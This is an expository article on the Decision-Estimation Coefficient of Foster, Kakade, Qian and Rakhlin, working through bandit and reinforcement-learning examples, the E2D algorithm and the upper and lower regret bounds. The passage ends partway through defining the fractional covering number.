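# The Decision-Estimation Coefficient: a complexity measure for learning by interaction

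## What problem does the Decision-Estimation Coefficient address, and how is it defined?

In machine learning theory, the Decision-Estimation Coefficient (DEC) measures how hard it is to learn to act well in an unknown environment when the learner can find out about it only by acting in it. Dylan Foster, Sham Kakade, Jian Qian and Alexander Rakhlin introduced it in 2021. For a set of environments that the learner considers possible, the DEC is the reward the learner must give up in one round, in the worst case, minus an amount that grows with how much that round reveals about which environment is the real one.

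Supervised learning had its own complexity measures decades earlier. In supervised learning, the learner receives a fixed set of examples, such as labeled photographs, and looks for a rule that will label new ones correctly. The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a set of candidate rules is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way, and it determines roughly how many examples the learner needs. If the set of rules is finite, the learner needs at most a number of examples proportional to the logarithm of the set's size. This theory relies almost entirely on one method, which is to choose the rule that best fits the data. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, point out that theorists could therefore study how hard a supervised problem is separately from how to solve it.

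That separation breaks down when the learner's choices determine what data it sees. A doctor who prescribes one treatment sees how the patient responds to it, but not how the same patient would have responded to another. Before 2021, theorists had answers for particular kinds of interactive problem and several general conditions that guaranteed learning, but no measure that was both necessary and sufficient for learning in an arbitrary set of possible environments.

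### Bandits and regret

The simplest interactive problem is the multi-armed bandit. In each of T rounds, the learner pulls one of A arms and sees a random reward from that arm alone. Regret is the expected reward the learner loses over all rounds compared with always making the best decision. If the best arm has a mean reward of 0.6 and the learner pulls an arm with a mean reward of 0.5 for 1,000 rounds, the regret is 100. A learner succeeds when its regret grows more slowly than T, because its average loss per round then shrinks to zero.

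Simply fitting the data fails here, as a two-armed example from Foster and Rakhlin shows. Arm 1 always gives a reward of 0.5, while arm 2 gives 1 with probability 0.75 and 0 otherwise. A greedy learner tries each arm once and then always pulls the arm with the higher average reward so far. With probability 0.25, its single trial of arm 2 gives 0. The learner then stays on arm 1 forever, and its expected reward in each round is 0.25 lower than it would be on arm 2. If the learner could see both rewards each round, the same greedy rule would soon switch to arm 2.

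The logarithm of the number of possibilities also fails to predict regret, although it predicts how much data supervised learning needs. Suppose one of 1,024 arms pays 1, the others pay 0.5, and the learner does not know which arm is the good one. The base-2 logarithm of 1,024 is 10, so ten bits would be enough to identify the good arm, but pulling a bad arm rules out only that arm. Even with no noise in the rewards, the learner will on average make about 512 wrong pulls before finding the good arm, for a regret of about 256.

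A small change to the problem can remove most of this regret. Foster and Rakhlin describe a bandit with A ordinary arms and a few "cheating" arms, one for each binary digit of the best arm's number. A cheating arm never gives a reward above zero, but its average reward reveals its digit. With 1,024 ordinary arms there are ten cheating arms, and a learner can identify the best arm by sampling each of them several times. Many standard bandit algorithms are optimistic, meaning they pull the arm whose reward could still plausibly be the highest. An optimistic learner never pulls a cheating arm, because no possible environment makes one the best choice, so its regret is still of order √(AT). The eluder dimension, an earlier complexity measure, bounds the regret of optimistic algorithms, so it doesn't reflect the improvement that cheating arms make possible. A measure that works for every problem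 has to account for the information a learner can get from a bad decision.

### One protocol for bandits and reinforcement learning

In episodic reinforcement learning, each round is an episode of H steps. At each step the learner observes a state, takes an action, collects a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a random choice of action, to every state at every step. Regret compares the learner's expected total reward per episode with that of the best policy.

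Both problems fit a protocol called Decision Making with Structured Observations. In each round:

1. The learner picks a decision π, possibly at random.
2. The environment draws a reward r and an observation o from a probability distribution that depends on π.
3. The learner sees r and o.

A model M assigns to each decision π a distribution M(π) over the reward and observation that follow. One fixed model, the true model, generates the data in every round. The learner does not know the true model, but it has a model class ℳ, a set of candidate models, and assumes that the true model is in ℳ. This assumption, called realizability, is strong because the basic theory gives no guarantee when ℳ leaves out the true model.

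In a bandit, the decision is an arm and the observation is empty. In episodic reinforcement learning, the decision is a whole policy, the reward is the episode's total, and the observation is the trajectory, the full record of states, actions and rewards. The protocol also covers the case of a doctor who sees a patient's history before choosing a treatment. The decision is then a function from histories to treatments, and the history is part of the observation.

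What the learner observes besides the reward can greatly change how many episodes it needs. Suppose an episode has 20 steps with two actions at each step, and one sequence of actions gives a total reward of 1 while every other sequence gives 0. If the learner sees only the total, it may have to try up to about a million sequences. If the state also shows at each step whether the actions so far are correct, the learner can work out the sequence one step at a time, after at most 20 failed episodes. The rewards and policies are the same in both cases, so a measure based only on rewards would have the same value for both.

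### The definition

The DEC needs a way to say how much a round reveals, and for this it uses the squared Hellinger distance. For two distributions P and Q over a finite set of outcomes x, it is

D²_H(P, Q) = Σₓ (√P(x) − √Q(x))²

For continuous outcomes, an integral replaces the sum. The distance is zero when P and Q are equal and reaches its maximum, 2, when no outcome is possible under both. For two coins that land heads with probabilities 0.5 and 0.6, the distance is (√0.6 − √0.5)² + (√0.4 − √0.5)², or about 0.0101. The number of samples needed to tell the two apart is roughly the reciprocal of the distance, here on the order of a hundred tosses. Raising the second coin's probability of heads to 0.7 doubles the gap between the two probabilities and roughly quadruples the distance, to 0.042.

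Write f^M(π) for the average reward of decision π under model M, and π_M for the decision with the highest average reward under M. Let M̄ be the reference model, which is the learner's current guess at the true model. For a number γ (gamma) greater than zero, the DEC is

dec_γ(ℳ, M̄) = inf_p sup_{M ∈ ℳ} E_{π∼p} [ f^M(π_M) − f^M(π) − γ · D²_H(M(π), M̄(π)) ]

Here p is a probability distribution over decisions, and E averages over decisions π drawn from p. The difference f^M(π_M) − f^M(π) is the regret of decision π if M is the true model. The Hellinger term measures the information the decision yields by how different its results would look under M and under the learner's guess. Gamma sets how much weight this information gets relative to regret.

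One can read the formula as a game in which the learner first commits to p, and an adversary who sees p then picks the model M that makes the bracket as large as possible. The bracket grows with the reward the learner loses and shrinks by gamma for every unit of evidence that the guess M̄ is wrong. The adversary's best choice is therefore a model in which the learner does badly and has little chance of noticing. The DEC is small when the learner can find a p that, whatever the model, either yields good reward or exposes the mistake in M̄, and large when no such p exists.

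The reference model need not belong to the class, because good estimators often average several models, weighted by how well each fits the data so far. Foster and Rakhlin therefore define the DEC of a whole class as the largest value over all such averages. The definition concerns a single round. The bounds on total regret come from an algorithm, Estimation-to-Decisions (E2D), that updates the guess and solves the game again in each round.

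### Ten arms by hand

Suppose a bandit has ten arms. Under the reference model, every arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The model class contains the reference model and ten alternatives, each of which raises the probability to 0.6 for a different arm.

Let the learner pull arm i with probability p_i. If the adversary picks the alternative that raises arm i, the learner loses 0.1 whenever it pulls another arm, for an expected regret of 0.1·(1 − p_i). It gets information only when it pulls arm i, because every other arm behaves as the reference model predicts. The expected information is 0.0101·p_i, and the value of the game is

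0.1 − p_i · (0.1 + 0.0101·γ)

This is largest for the arm that the learner pulls least. The learner therefore does best by making its least-pulled arm as likely as possible, which means pulling each of the ten arms with probability 0.1. The DEC is then 0.09 − 0.00101·γ, or about 0.08 at γ = 10 and 0.04 at γ = 50. A learner that always pulls arm 1 does worse, with a value of 0.1 at every γ, because the adversary can raise another arm's mean reward without the learner finding out. A learner that pulls arm 1 half the time and splits the rest evenly among the other arms gets about 0.066 at γ = 50. Above a γ of about 89, the formula is negative, so the adversary does better by picking the reference model itself, which gives zero.

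If the learner instead sees the rewards of all ten arms in every round, whichever arm it pulls, the regret is unchanged but each pull yields the full 0.0101 of information. The penalty is therefore ten times larger, and the DEC is 0.09 − 0.0101·γ until it reaches zero. A γ of 5 lowers the DEC to about 0.04, while the ordinary bandit needs a γ of 50 to reach the same value.

In a richer class, the adversary can also choose the size of the gap, Δ. For small gaps around 0.5, the squared Hellinger distance is close to Δ², so with A arms the value of the game is about Δ − γΔ²/A, leaving out a factor close to 1. The adversary's best gap is A/(2γ), which gives a value of A/(4γ). As γ grows, the adversary chooses smaller gaps, and the DEC shrinks towards zero without reaching it. In general, the DEC for A unrelated arms is A/γ, up to a constant factor.

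With full information the rate is 1/γ, however many arms there are. The learner achieves this by pulling the arm that looks best under the reference model. If a different arm is best under the true model M, then the average reward of at least one of these two arms must differ between M and the reference model by at least half the regret. For rewards between 0 and 1, this difference is at most D, the unsquared Hellinger distance between that arm's reward distributions under the two models, so the regret is at most 2D. The learner sees every arm's reward, so the round yields information of at least D². The value of the game is therefore at most 2D − γD², which never exceeds 1/γ.

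### Why the distance compares whole distributions

Measuring information by the squared gap in average reward would make the definition simpler, but it would miss information that rewards carry beyond their averages. Suppose a bandit has 1,024 arms whose rewards follow a bell curve with average 0.5, except that one arm has a slightly higher average. In each reward from that arm, overwrite the thirtieth through thirty-ninth binary digits with the arm's own number. This moves the average by less than one part in a hundred million. Yet a learner that pulls the arm once and reads those digits has almost certainly found the best arm, since under the reference model they would match the arm's number only about once in a thousand pulls.

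The squared Hellinger distance between the two reward distributions for that arm is above 1.9, close to its maximum, however small the gap between their means. Pulling each arm once is therefore enough. If the gap is 0.05, its square is only 0.0025, and a coefficient built on squared gaps would not distinguish this problem from an ordinary bandit in which each arm needs hundreds of pulls.

Foster and Rakhlin give a cleaner version, in which the best arm has a reward of 1 with probability 0.75 and 0 otherwise, while all other arms have bell-curve rewards with average 0.5. A reward of exactly 0 or 1 identifies the best arm, and the squared Hellinger distance between the two kinds of reward distribution is 2. With ten arms and a reference model in which every arm follows the bell curve, choosing arms uniformly at random gives a value of 0.225 − 0.2·γ, which reaches zero when γ is just above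 1. If the squared gap in average reward replaced the squared Hellinger distance, the value would be 0.225 − 0.00625·γ, which reaches zero only at γ = 36.

Other distances between distributions would also detect the hidden digits, but Hellinger distance has two properties that the theory needs. First, its square is never larger than the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which standard methods for estimating distributions keep small, so a learner can keep its Hellinger error small too. Second, its square is never smaller than the square of the total variation distance, which limits how well any statistical test can separate two distributions. If the Hellinger distance is small, no test can reliably distinguish the models, and proofs that every algorithm must suffer regret rely on this.

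The squared gap is still useful. When rewards follow a bell curve with variance 1 and only the average is unknown, the squared Hellinger distance equals the squared gap up to constant factors, so little is lost by switching. Using the squared gap also makes learning easier, because the learner has to estimate only average rewards. The regret bounds can be tighter too, since many models may share the same average rewards and the learner need not tell them apart. A DEC built on the squared gap can also be easier to calculate. Foster and Rakhlin show that it equals exactly (A − 1)/(4γ) when the average rewards of the A arms can be any real numbers. For ten arms at gamma 50 that is 0.045, slightly above the 0.04 of the hand calculation because the adversary has more models to choose from.

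### Irrelevant and garbled observations

The DEC ignores irrelevant data, as any sensible measure of the difficulty of learning should. Suppose the learner also receives a weather report in each round that is unrelated to the rewards and to which model is true. The adversary could pick a weather pattern that differs from the learner's guess, but this would only hurt the adversary by giving the learner more evidence that the guess is wrong. The adversary therefore picks the weather pattern the learner expects, and the reports don't change the DEC.

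Blurring, merging or deleting parts of the observations never lowers the DEC. Processing data cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart, so the Hellinger term cannot grow, while the regret of each decision stays the same. For example, deleting the extra rewards from the full-information version of the ten-arm problem gives the ordinary bandit, and raises the DEC at gamma 5 from about 0.04 to 0.085.

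## How does the coefficient turn into upper and lower bounds on regret?

The DEC describes a single round, while regret adds up over T rounds. In *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making*, Foster, Kakade and colleagues (2021) showed that the E2D algorithm has regret of at most T times the DEC, plus a term for the error in estimating the model. They also proved that for every algorithm, there is some model in the class on which its regret is at least an amount determined by a restricted version of the DEC.

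### The E2D algorithm

E2D needs a value of gamma and an online estimator, which is any procedure that takes the data so far and outputs a model. In each round t:

1. The estimator reads all past decisions, rewards and observations and outputs a model M̂ₜ.
2. The learner solves the min-max problem in the definition of the DEC, with M̂ₜ as the reference model. The solution is a distribution pₜ over decisions.
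3. The learner draws a decision from pₜ and sees the reward and observation.
4. The learner adds this result to the data.

The estimator has an ordinary prediction task, which is to forecast the result of the next decision. It does not need to consider exploration, because step 2 takes care of that. If M* is the true model, the estimator's total error is

Est = Σₜ E_{π∼pₜ} [ D²_H(M*(π), M̂ₜ(π)) ]

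This sum weights each decision by the learner's probability of making it, so even a large estimation error about a decision the learner never makes adds nothing to the total.

For a finite model class, Vladimir Vovk's aggregating algorithm is a suitable estimator. It starts with equal weights on all models. After each round, it multiplies each model's weight by the probability that model assigned to the observed outcome. Its estimate is the weighted average of the models. Its expected total error is at most the natural logarithm of the number of models, however many rounds there are. This bound is about 6.9 for a thousand models and 13.8 for a million.

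The logarithm comes from giving all N models equal starting weights. The true model begins with weight 1/N, so the estimator's forecasts assign the full record of results at least 1/N of the probability that the true model assigns it. The logarithm of the true model's probability divided by the forecasts' probability is then at most log N. Its expected value is the expected sum of the Kullback-Leibler divergences between the true model and the forecasts, and each divergence is at least as large as the corresponding squared Hellinger distance.

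For an infinite class, Foster and colleagues replace log N with an estimation complexity. Let N(ε) be the smallest number of models such that every model in the class is within Hellinger distance ε of one of them at every decision. The estimation complexity is the minimum of log N(ε) + ε²T over ε. It is roughly d for a class with d numerical parameters, ignoring logarithms, and grows as a power of T for richer classes.

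### The proof of the upper bound

Write f*(π) for the average reward of decision π under M*, and π* for the best decision. In round t, the learner's expected regret and the estimator's expected error are

regretₜ = E_{π∼pₜ} [ f*(π*) − f*(π) ]

errorₜ = E_{π∼pₜ} [ D²_H(M*(π), M̂ₜ(π)) ]

Subtracting gamma times the error and adding it back changes nothing:

regretₜ = (regretₜ − γ · errorₜ) + γ · errorₜ

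The bracket is the adversary's payoff in the DEC game when the adversary picks M*. By realizability, M* is in the class, so the bracket is at most the largest payoff that any model in the class would give. E2D chose pₜ to make that largest payoff as small as possible, so it equals dec_γ(ℳ, M̂ₜ). Therefore

regretₜ ≤ dec_γ(ℳ, M̂ₜ) + γ · errorₜ

Summing over all rounds gives

Regret ≤ T · dec_γ(ℳ) + γ · Est

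Here dec_γ(ℳ) is the DEC of the whole class, which covers the weighted averages of models that the aggregating algorithm outputs. If the class contains N models, the expected regret is therefore at most T · dec_γ(ℳ) + γ log N.

The proof uses nothing specific to bandits or reinforcement learning. If the learner's regret in some round is much larger than the DEC, the estimator must have made a sizable error in that round, and the sum of those errors is bounded. Raising γ lowers the first term of the regret bound, T · DEC, and raises the second, γ · Est. When the DEC is c/γ for a constant c, the best choice is γ = √(cT/Est), which gives regret at most 2√(cT · Est).

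The learner also doesn't have to solve the min-max problem exactly. If the adversary's payoff against a simpler rule never exceeds some number, the same proof holds with that number in place of the DEC.

The proof would fail if the learner always played the best decision under M̂ₜ, because a small estimation error would not guarantee small regret. In the earlier two-armed example, a greedy learner can get stuck on arm 1, the worse arm. The estimator then predicts every reward correctly and its error stops growing, but the learner keeps losing 0.25 per round. In the DEC game, always pulling arm 1 has a value of at least 0.25 no matter how large gamma is.

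### Inverse gap weighting

For ordinary bandits, a simple formula can replace the min-max problem. Let gap_i be the difference between the highest estimated mean reward and the estimated mean of arm i. Inverse gap weighting pulls arm i with probability

p_i = 1 / (λ + 2γ · gap_i)

where λ is the number between 1 and A that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the estimated means of three arms are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3. At γ = 50, the probabilities are about 0.88, 0.09 and 0.03. At γ = 5 they are about 0.48, 0.32 and 0.20, so the learner explores much more.

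The formula follows from what the adversary can do when the DEC measures information by squared gaps in average reward. To make arm i the best arm, the adversary raises its mean above the estimate. The less often the learner pulls that arm, the further the adversary can raise it at the same cost. With the best choice of means, its payoff is

(estimated mean of arm i) − (learner's expected estimated reward) + 1/(4γp_i) − 1/(4γ)

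If an arm looks 0.3 worse than the leader, the adversary's payoff for raising it starts 0.3 lower, so the learner can let that arm's 1/(4γp_i) term be 0.3 larger. Doing this for every arm gives p_i = 1/(λ + 4γ · gap_i), and the adversary then gets the same payoff whichever arm it raises. Foster and Rakhlin show that this version attains the exact value of the game, (A − 1)/(4γ). With 2γ in place of 4γ, the learner explores somewhat more and the guarantee is at most A/γ, which is enough for the regret bound.

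Naoki Abe and Philip Long introduced the rule in 1999. Foster and Rakhlin later built the SquareCB algorithm around it for bandits in which the learner sees side information before each choice. SquareCB is part of the open-source library Vowpal Wabbit, and Foster and Rakhlin list Uber, Adyen and Expedia among the companies with documented uses of the algorithm or its weighting rule.

One can also prove the A/γ bound without a formula for p. If the number of decisions is finite and rewards are bounded, the value of the DEC game stays the same when the adversary moves first and announces a probability distribution over models, called a prior. The learner can then draw a model from the prior and play that model's best decision. This strategy, called posterior sampling, guarantees a value of at most A/γ for every prior. It cannot always replace solving the min-max problem, because, like an optimistic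 learner, it never pulls the cheating arms from the earlier example.

### The upper bound for ten arms

Consider all bandits with ten arms that pay either 0 or 1, over 10,000 rounds. The class has ten unknown parameters, so its estimation complexity is about 10, ignoring logarithms. But the learner only has to find the best arm, and can do so without knowing all ten means precisely. Foster and colleagues prove a second upper bound that uses this:

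Regret ≤ 2 · min_γ max{ T · dec_γ(ℳ), γ · log A }

The logarithm is now of the number of possible best decisions, which is ten, and log 10 is about 2.30. The proof analyzes the version of the problem in which the learner knows the prior, so it shows that a suitable algorithm exists without constructing one. Foster and other coauthors later gave an explicit algorithm.

If the DEC is taken to be A/γ, the two terms inside the maximum are 100,000/γ and 2.30γ. They are equal when γ is about 208, where both are about 480, so the regret is at most about 960. Foster and colleagues give a looser bound, 4√(AT log A), which is about 1,920 here. Using (A − 1)/(4γ) instead of A/γ lowers the bound to about 455.

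These figures are for the worst ten-armed bandit and can be weak for a particular one. If one arm is 0.1 better than the other nine, picking arms at random loses only 900 over 10,000 rounds, so a bound of 960 doesn't show that a cleverer algorithm does better. If the gap is 0.5, random play loses 4,500, and the same bound guarantees a much smaller loss.

### The lower bound and localization

For the lower bound, Foster and colleagues show that for every algorithm there is some model in the class on which

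Regret ≳ max_γ min{ T · dec_γ^loc(ℳ), γ }

The symbol ≳ leaves out constants and a logarithmic factor, and γ ranges over values of at least about √T. The superscript stands for localization, which means the adversary may pick only models whose best decision beats the reference model's best decision by at most about γ/T, or γ over the whole run. This version of the theorem bounds regret with moderate probability. A companion theorem bounds expected regret, but limits the adversary further, to models under which every decision has nearly the same regret as under the reference model.

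Without localization, T times the DEC can be far above a good learner's regret. In the earlier noiseless bandit, one of 1,024 arms has reward 1 instead of 0.5, and under the reference model every arm has reward 0.5. At γ = 100 the DEC is about 0.30, so T times the DEC is about 3,000 over 10,000 rounds. Yet a learner that tries the arms one after another has regret of at most 512, because it incurs no more regret once it finds the good arm. The DEC covers only one round, so it cannot reflect this. Localization at γ = 100 allows a difference of only about 0.01, which excludes all 1,024 alternatives. Applying the theorem to a shorter run of a few hundred rounds gives a useful lower bound for this bandit. The bound is proportional to the number of arms, up to logarithms, and it also holds for longer runs because regret never decreases as rounds are added.

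### Why no algorithm can do better

The proof starts from an arbitrary algorithm. Suppose it runs for T rounds in an environment that follows the reference model M̄, and let p̄ be the average share of rounds that it gives to each decision. Since p̄ is a distribution over decisions, the learner could have chosen it in the one-round game. By the definition of the DEC, some model M within the localization radius then satisfies

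(regret of p̄ under M) ≥ dec_γ + γ · (information from p̄)

where the information is the average squared Hellinger distance between M and M̄ over decisions drawn from p̄.

If M is the true model, the algorithm will see different data and may behave differently. But if its decisions produce nearly the same results under M and the reference model, its behavior can change only slightly. Foster and colleagues show that this change can reduce the algorithm's regret by at most gamma times the information per round, up to constants, as long as its regret stays below about gamma. This cancels the information term and leaves a regret of about dec_γ per round on M. An algorithm that does well on the reference model therefore hasn't learned enough to rule out some alternative on which it does badly.

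Foster and Rakhlin work through such an argument for bandits with Gaussian rewards, and it carries over to ten arms with rewards of 0 or 1. Suppose arm 1 gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.51 and the other nine with probability 0.50. If the learner pulls arm 1 in fewer than half of 10,000 rounds on average, its expected regret is at least 50. Otherwise the other nine arms share at most 5,000 pulls on average, so at least one of them, say arm 7, gets at most 556.

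Raising arm 7's probability to 0.52 makes it the best arm. Only pulls of arm 7 can reveal the change, and 556 pulls are too few to reliably distinguish 0.50 from 0.52. By Pinsker's inequality, which bounds the total variation distance by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the share of rounds that the learner gives to arm 7 can rise by at most 0.472. That share was at most 0.056 before the change, so the learner still spends at least 47% of its rounds on arms that are at least 0.01 worse. Every algorithm therefore has an expected regret of at least 47 in one of these ten-armed bandits.

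The general theorem gives the right growth rate here, but not a useful numerical bound. The localized DEC is of order A/γ once γ is above about √(AT), because the gaps the adversary prefers are then small enough to satisfy the localization constraint. At γ = √(AT), both T · A/γ and γ equal √(AT), or about 316. The regret must therefore be at least 316 times some constant, but that constant is very small. Foster and colleagues call their constants "rather loose", and following them through the proof gives a lower bound on regret of less than 0.1.

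### When is a model class learnable?

The upper and lower bounds have nearly the same form, but gamma is multiplied by the estimation complexity only in the upper bound. If that complexity grows slowly enough, the DEC alone decides whether a learner can achieve regret of order T^p for some p below 1. Foster and colleagues call a class with this property learnable. Their theorem has these conditions:

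- Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the models' probability densities are bounded.
- The class contains a model under which every decision has the same average reward.
- The class is convex, meaning that the average of any two models in it is also in it.
- The estimation complexity grows no faster than T^q for some q below 1, ignoring logarithms.

Under these conditions, if the DEC falls at least as fast as γ^(−ρ) for some ρ above zero, some algorithm achieves regret of order T^p with p below 1. If the DEC falls more slowly than every such power, no algorithm achieves such a rate. This impossibility result holds even for classes whose models are hard to estimate.

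The exponent p comes from balancing the two terms of the upper bound. If the DEC is γ^(−ρ) and the estimation complexity is T^q, the terms T · γ^(−ρ) and γ · T^q are equal at γ = T^((1−q)/(1+ρ)). The regret is then of order T^p with p = (1+qρ)/(1+ρ), which is below 1 whenever q is below 1 and ρ is above zero. With ρ = 1, as for ordinary bandits, p is 1/2 when q is 0 and rises to 3/4 when q is 1/2.

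Learnability in this sense is stricter than requiring the average loss per round to shrink to zero. Regret of order T/log T meets that weaker requirement, but it eventually exceeds T^p for every p below 1. The theorem also doesn't limit how long learning takes. A bandit with a billion arms is learnable, but the learner needs on the order of a billion rounds before its average loss becomes small.

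Later results relaxed two of the conditions. *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient* (2023) strengthened the lower bound to allow reference models that are averages of models in the class, which removes the need for convexity. Foster and colleagues' refined theorem replaces the estimation complexity of the models with that of the decisions, under mild technical assumptions. A class can then be learnable even if its models are too varied to estimate, as long as a small enough set of decisions contains a near-optimal one for every model.

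## What does it say about particular bandit and reinforcement learning problems, and where is it loose?

A learnable class can still take impractically long to learn, so the rates for particular problems matter more than learnability. Foster and colleagues worked out the DEC's lower bound on regret for nine standard problems. In the table, "tight" means that the best possible regret grows at the same rate as this bound, ignoring logarithms and powers of the episode length H. A Markov decision process (MDP) is the kind of environment described earlier for episodic reinforcement learning, with states, actions and random transitions.

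| Problem | What the learner assumes | DEC lower bound | Tight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite-armed bandit | A unrelated arms | √(AT) | Yes |
| Finite-armed bandit with a gap | The best arm beats the others by at least Δ | A/Δ | Yes |
| Linear bandit | Average reward is a weighted sum of d known features | √(dT) | No, the best rate is d√T |
| Lipschitz bandit | Decisions are points in d dimensions, and nearby ones have similar rewards | T^((d+1)/(d+2)) | Yes |
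| ReLU bandit | Reward is flat until a weighted sum of d features passes a threshold | 2^d | Yes |
| Tabular reinforcement learning | S states, A actions and H steps, with no further structure | √(HSAT) | Yes |
| Linear MDP | Transitions and rewards are linear in d known features | √(dT) | No, the best rate is d√T |
| Reinforcement learning with linear optimal values | The best achievable future reward is linear in d known features | 2^d | Yes |
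| The same, with deterministic transitions | As above, with no randomness in the transitions | d | Yes |

Some of these problems are learnable only in a weak sense. In a ten-dimensional Lipschitz bandit, the average loss per round after T rounds shrinks like T^(−1/12), so cutting it to a tenth takes a trillion times as many rounds. In a ReLU bandit, there are exponentially many possible directions, spaced so far apart that any one decision earns a reward above the flat level for at most one of them. The learner has to try them one by one, as in a bandit with exponentially many arms.

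### Tabular reinforcement learning

With 10 states, 4 actions and 5 steps, there are 4^50, or about 10^30, policies that assign an action to every state at every step. Learning would be infeasible if these policies were unrelated arms, but their values all depend on the same 200 combinations of step, state and action. If a policy's value differs between two models, the models must differ on the reward or the next state at some combination the policy visits, and the trajectory shows the reward and next state that occurred there. Without the trajectory, the learner would need a number of episodes exponential in H, as in the earlier 20-step example.

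To bound the DEC, Foster and colleagues extended inverse gap weighting to policies. For each combination of step, state and action, the learner uses its estimated model to find the policy that maximizes

(probability of reaching the combination) / (2HSA + η · gap)

Here the gap is how much worse the policy looks than the best one, and η is proportional to γ. The resulting list of policies is a policy cover. The learner adds the policy that looks best to this list and applies inverse gap weighting to the whole list.

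Dividing by the gap steers exploration toward policies that give up little reward. Suppose HSA is 200 and η is 10,000. One policy reaches a rare state with probability 0.20, but its estimated value is 0.5 below the best policy's. Another reaches it with probability 0.15, and its estimated value is only 0.01 below. Their scores are about 0.00004 and 0.0003, so the learner picks the second policy, which reaches the state three-quarters as often but gives up only a fiftieth as much estimated reward.

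This strategy guarantees a DEC of at most 95H³SA/γ. A policy can be much better than the learner thinks only if the estimate is wrong for some combinations, and the cover visits all of them often enough for the learner to detect the error. Combined with a suitable estimator, the strategy gives regret of order √(H⁴S³A²T). In the 200-combination example, this is about 220 times the optimal √(HSAT), leaving out constants and logarithms. Other algorithms come closer to the optimum, but this result showed that a learner can explore an MDP with a worst-case guarantee without relying on optimism.

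### Why linear values can be exponentially hard

Suppose the highest total reward that the learner can still collect after an action is a weighted sum of d known features of the state and action. Weisz and coauthors proved in 2021 that learning can take exponentially many episodes, even though only the d weights in this sum are unknown. The DEC's lower bound recovers their result. The following example, adapted from a construction that Wang and coauthors published the same year, shows how learning can take this long.

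In d dimensions, there are exponentially many unit vectors whose pairwise inner products lie between −1/4 and 1/4. Each vector is a state, and one of them, w, is secret. In state u, the learner chooses any other vector v. Let p = ⟨u, v⟩ + 1/2, which lies between 1/4 and 3/4.

- If v is the secret vector, the learner gets a reward of p and the episode ends.
- If v is any other vector, the learner pays p/2. It then moves to state v with probability p, and otherwise the episode ends.
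- At the last step, the reward is p · ⟨v, w⟩ for every choice.

The best choice in every state is w. From state v it is worth ⟨v, w⟩ + 1/2, so choosing v in state u is worth

−p/2 + p · (⟨v, w⟩ + 1/2) = p · ⟨v, w⟩

This is a weighted sum of the known features p · v, with the entries of w as the weights. Before the last step, what the learner sees depends on w only if it happens to choose w. The last step would reveal w, but an episode survives each earlier step with probability at most 3/4. With 50 steps, fewer than one episode in a million gets that far. The learner must therefore either guess among exponentially many vectors or wait for exponentially many episodes. If transitions are deterministic, randomness no longer prevents the learner from reaching the informative states, and the lower bound in the table falls to d.

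### How the DEC relates to earlier conditions

Before the DEC, theorists had proposed several conditions under which reinforcement learning is feasible. Many of them concern the Bellman error. To compute it, one takes a candidate's value for a state and action, subtracts both the reward received and the candidate's value for the next state, and averages the result. These errors form a table with a row for each policy and a column for each candidate. The Bellman rank is the rank of this table, meaning the fewest rows from which one can compute all the others as weighted sums. In tabular problems it is at most SA. Bilinear classes generalize this by writing the error as an inner product of two vectors, one depending on the policy and the other on the candidate.

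Foster and colleagues bound the DEC in terms of the Bellman rank, the eluder dimension and the corresponding dimension of a bilinear class. A small value of any one of these is therefore enough for a small DEC, but none of these conditions is known to be necessary for learning.

The resulting regret bounds are mostly useful for learners that model the environment's dynamics. Many reinforcement learning algorithms are model-free, meaning they estimate only the values of actions. They fit into the framework if the model class contains every MDP consistent with some candidate value function. But a thousand candidate value functions may be consistent with infinitely many MDPs, and the upper bound then includes a term for the difficulty of telling those MDPs apart.

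### The constrained DEC

The original lower bound relied on localization, had to localize more strictly to bound expected regret, and used only reference models from the class. Foster, Noah Golowich and Yanjun Han removed all three restrictions in *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient*. Where the original formula charges the adversary for information, their constrained DEC sets a limit on it:

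dec^c_ε(ℳ, M̄) = inf_p sup_{M ∈ ℳ} { E_{π∼p}[f^M(π_M) − f^M(π)] : E_{π∼p}[D²_H(M(π), M̄(π))] ≤ ε² }

The adversary may pick only models that satisfy the condition after the colon, and the value is zero if no model does. For a whole class, Foster, Golowich and Han again take the largest value over all reference models that are averages of models in the class, and they also let the adversary pick the reference model.

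Up to logarithmic factors, every algorithm has expected regret of at least T times this number at ε = √(1/T) on some model in the class. Under mild conditions, an extension of E2D has regret of at most about T times the same number at ε = √(Est/T), where Est is the estimation complexity.

For an ordinary bandit with A arms, if one arm is better by Δ, a learner that pulls all arms equally often gets about Δ²/A of information. The adversary can therefore use gaps of up to ε√A, and setting ε² = 1/T gives the familiar regret of about √(AT).

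The earlier noiseless bandit, in which one of 1,024 arms gives a reward of 1 and the rest give 0.5, shows why localization is no longer necessary. If the learner pulls every arm equally often, the average squared Hellinger distance between each alternative and the reference model, in which every arm gives 0.5, is 2/1,024. At 512 rounds this equals the limit of 1/T, so the alternatives are still allowed, and T times the constrained DEC is about 256. In longer runs the limit is smaller and excludes all the alternatives, so the value drops to zero. This is consistent with regret that stops growing once the learner has found the good arm.

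The original DEC gives an upper bound on the constrained one, but the reverse fails in general because a limit cannot always be replaced by a suitable penalty.

### The cost of estimation

The upper and lower bounds still use different values of ε, because only the upper bound includes the estimation complexity. For finite-armed bandits, the lower bound √(AT) is tight and the general upper bound is too high by a factor of √(log A), but for linear bandits, the upper bound d√T is tight and the lower bound √(dT) is too low. Dropping the estimation term from the upper bound would therefore fail for some classes, and so would adding it to the lower bound.

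The missing factor can be large. In a linear bandit with dimension d = 100, a learner needs about d²/0.1², or a million, rounds to bring the average loss down to 0.1, ignoring constants. The DEC's lower bound gives only d/0.1², or 10,000. *Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam with Interaction* (Chen, Foster and colleagues, 2024) attributes this gap to the method of proof. The DEC argument compares the reference model with one alternative at a time, so it measures how hard it is to detect that the reference model is wrong, but not how hard it is to find the right answer among many.

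To measure this second difficulty, they define the fractional covering number:

N(ℳ, Δ) = inf_p sup_{M ∈ ℳ} 1 / p(decisions with regret at most Δ under M)

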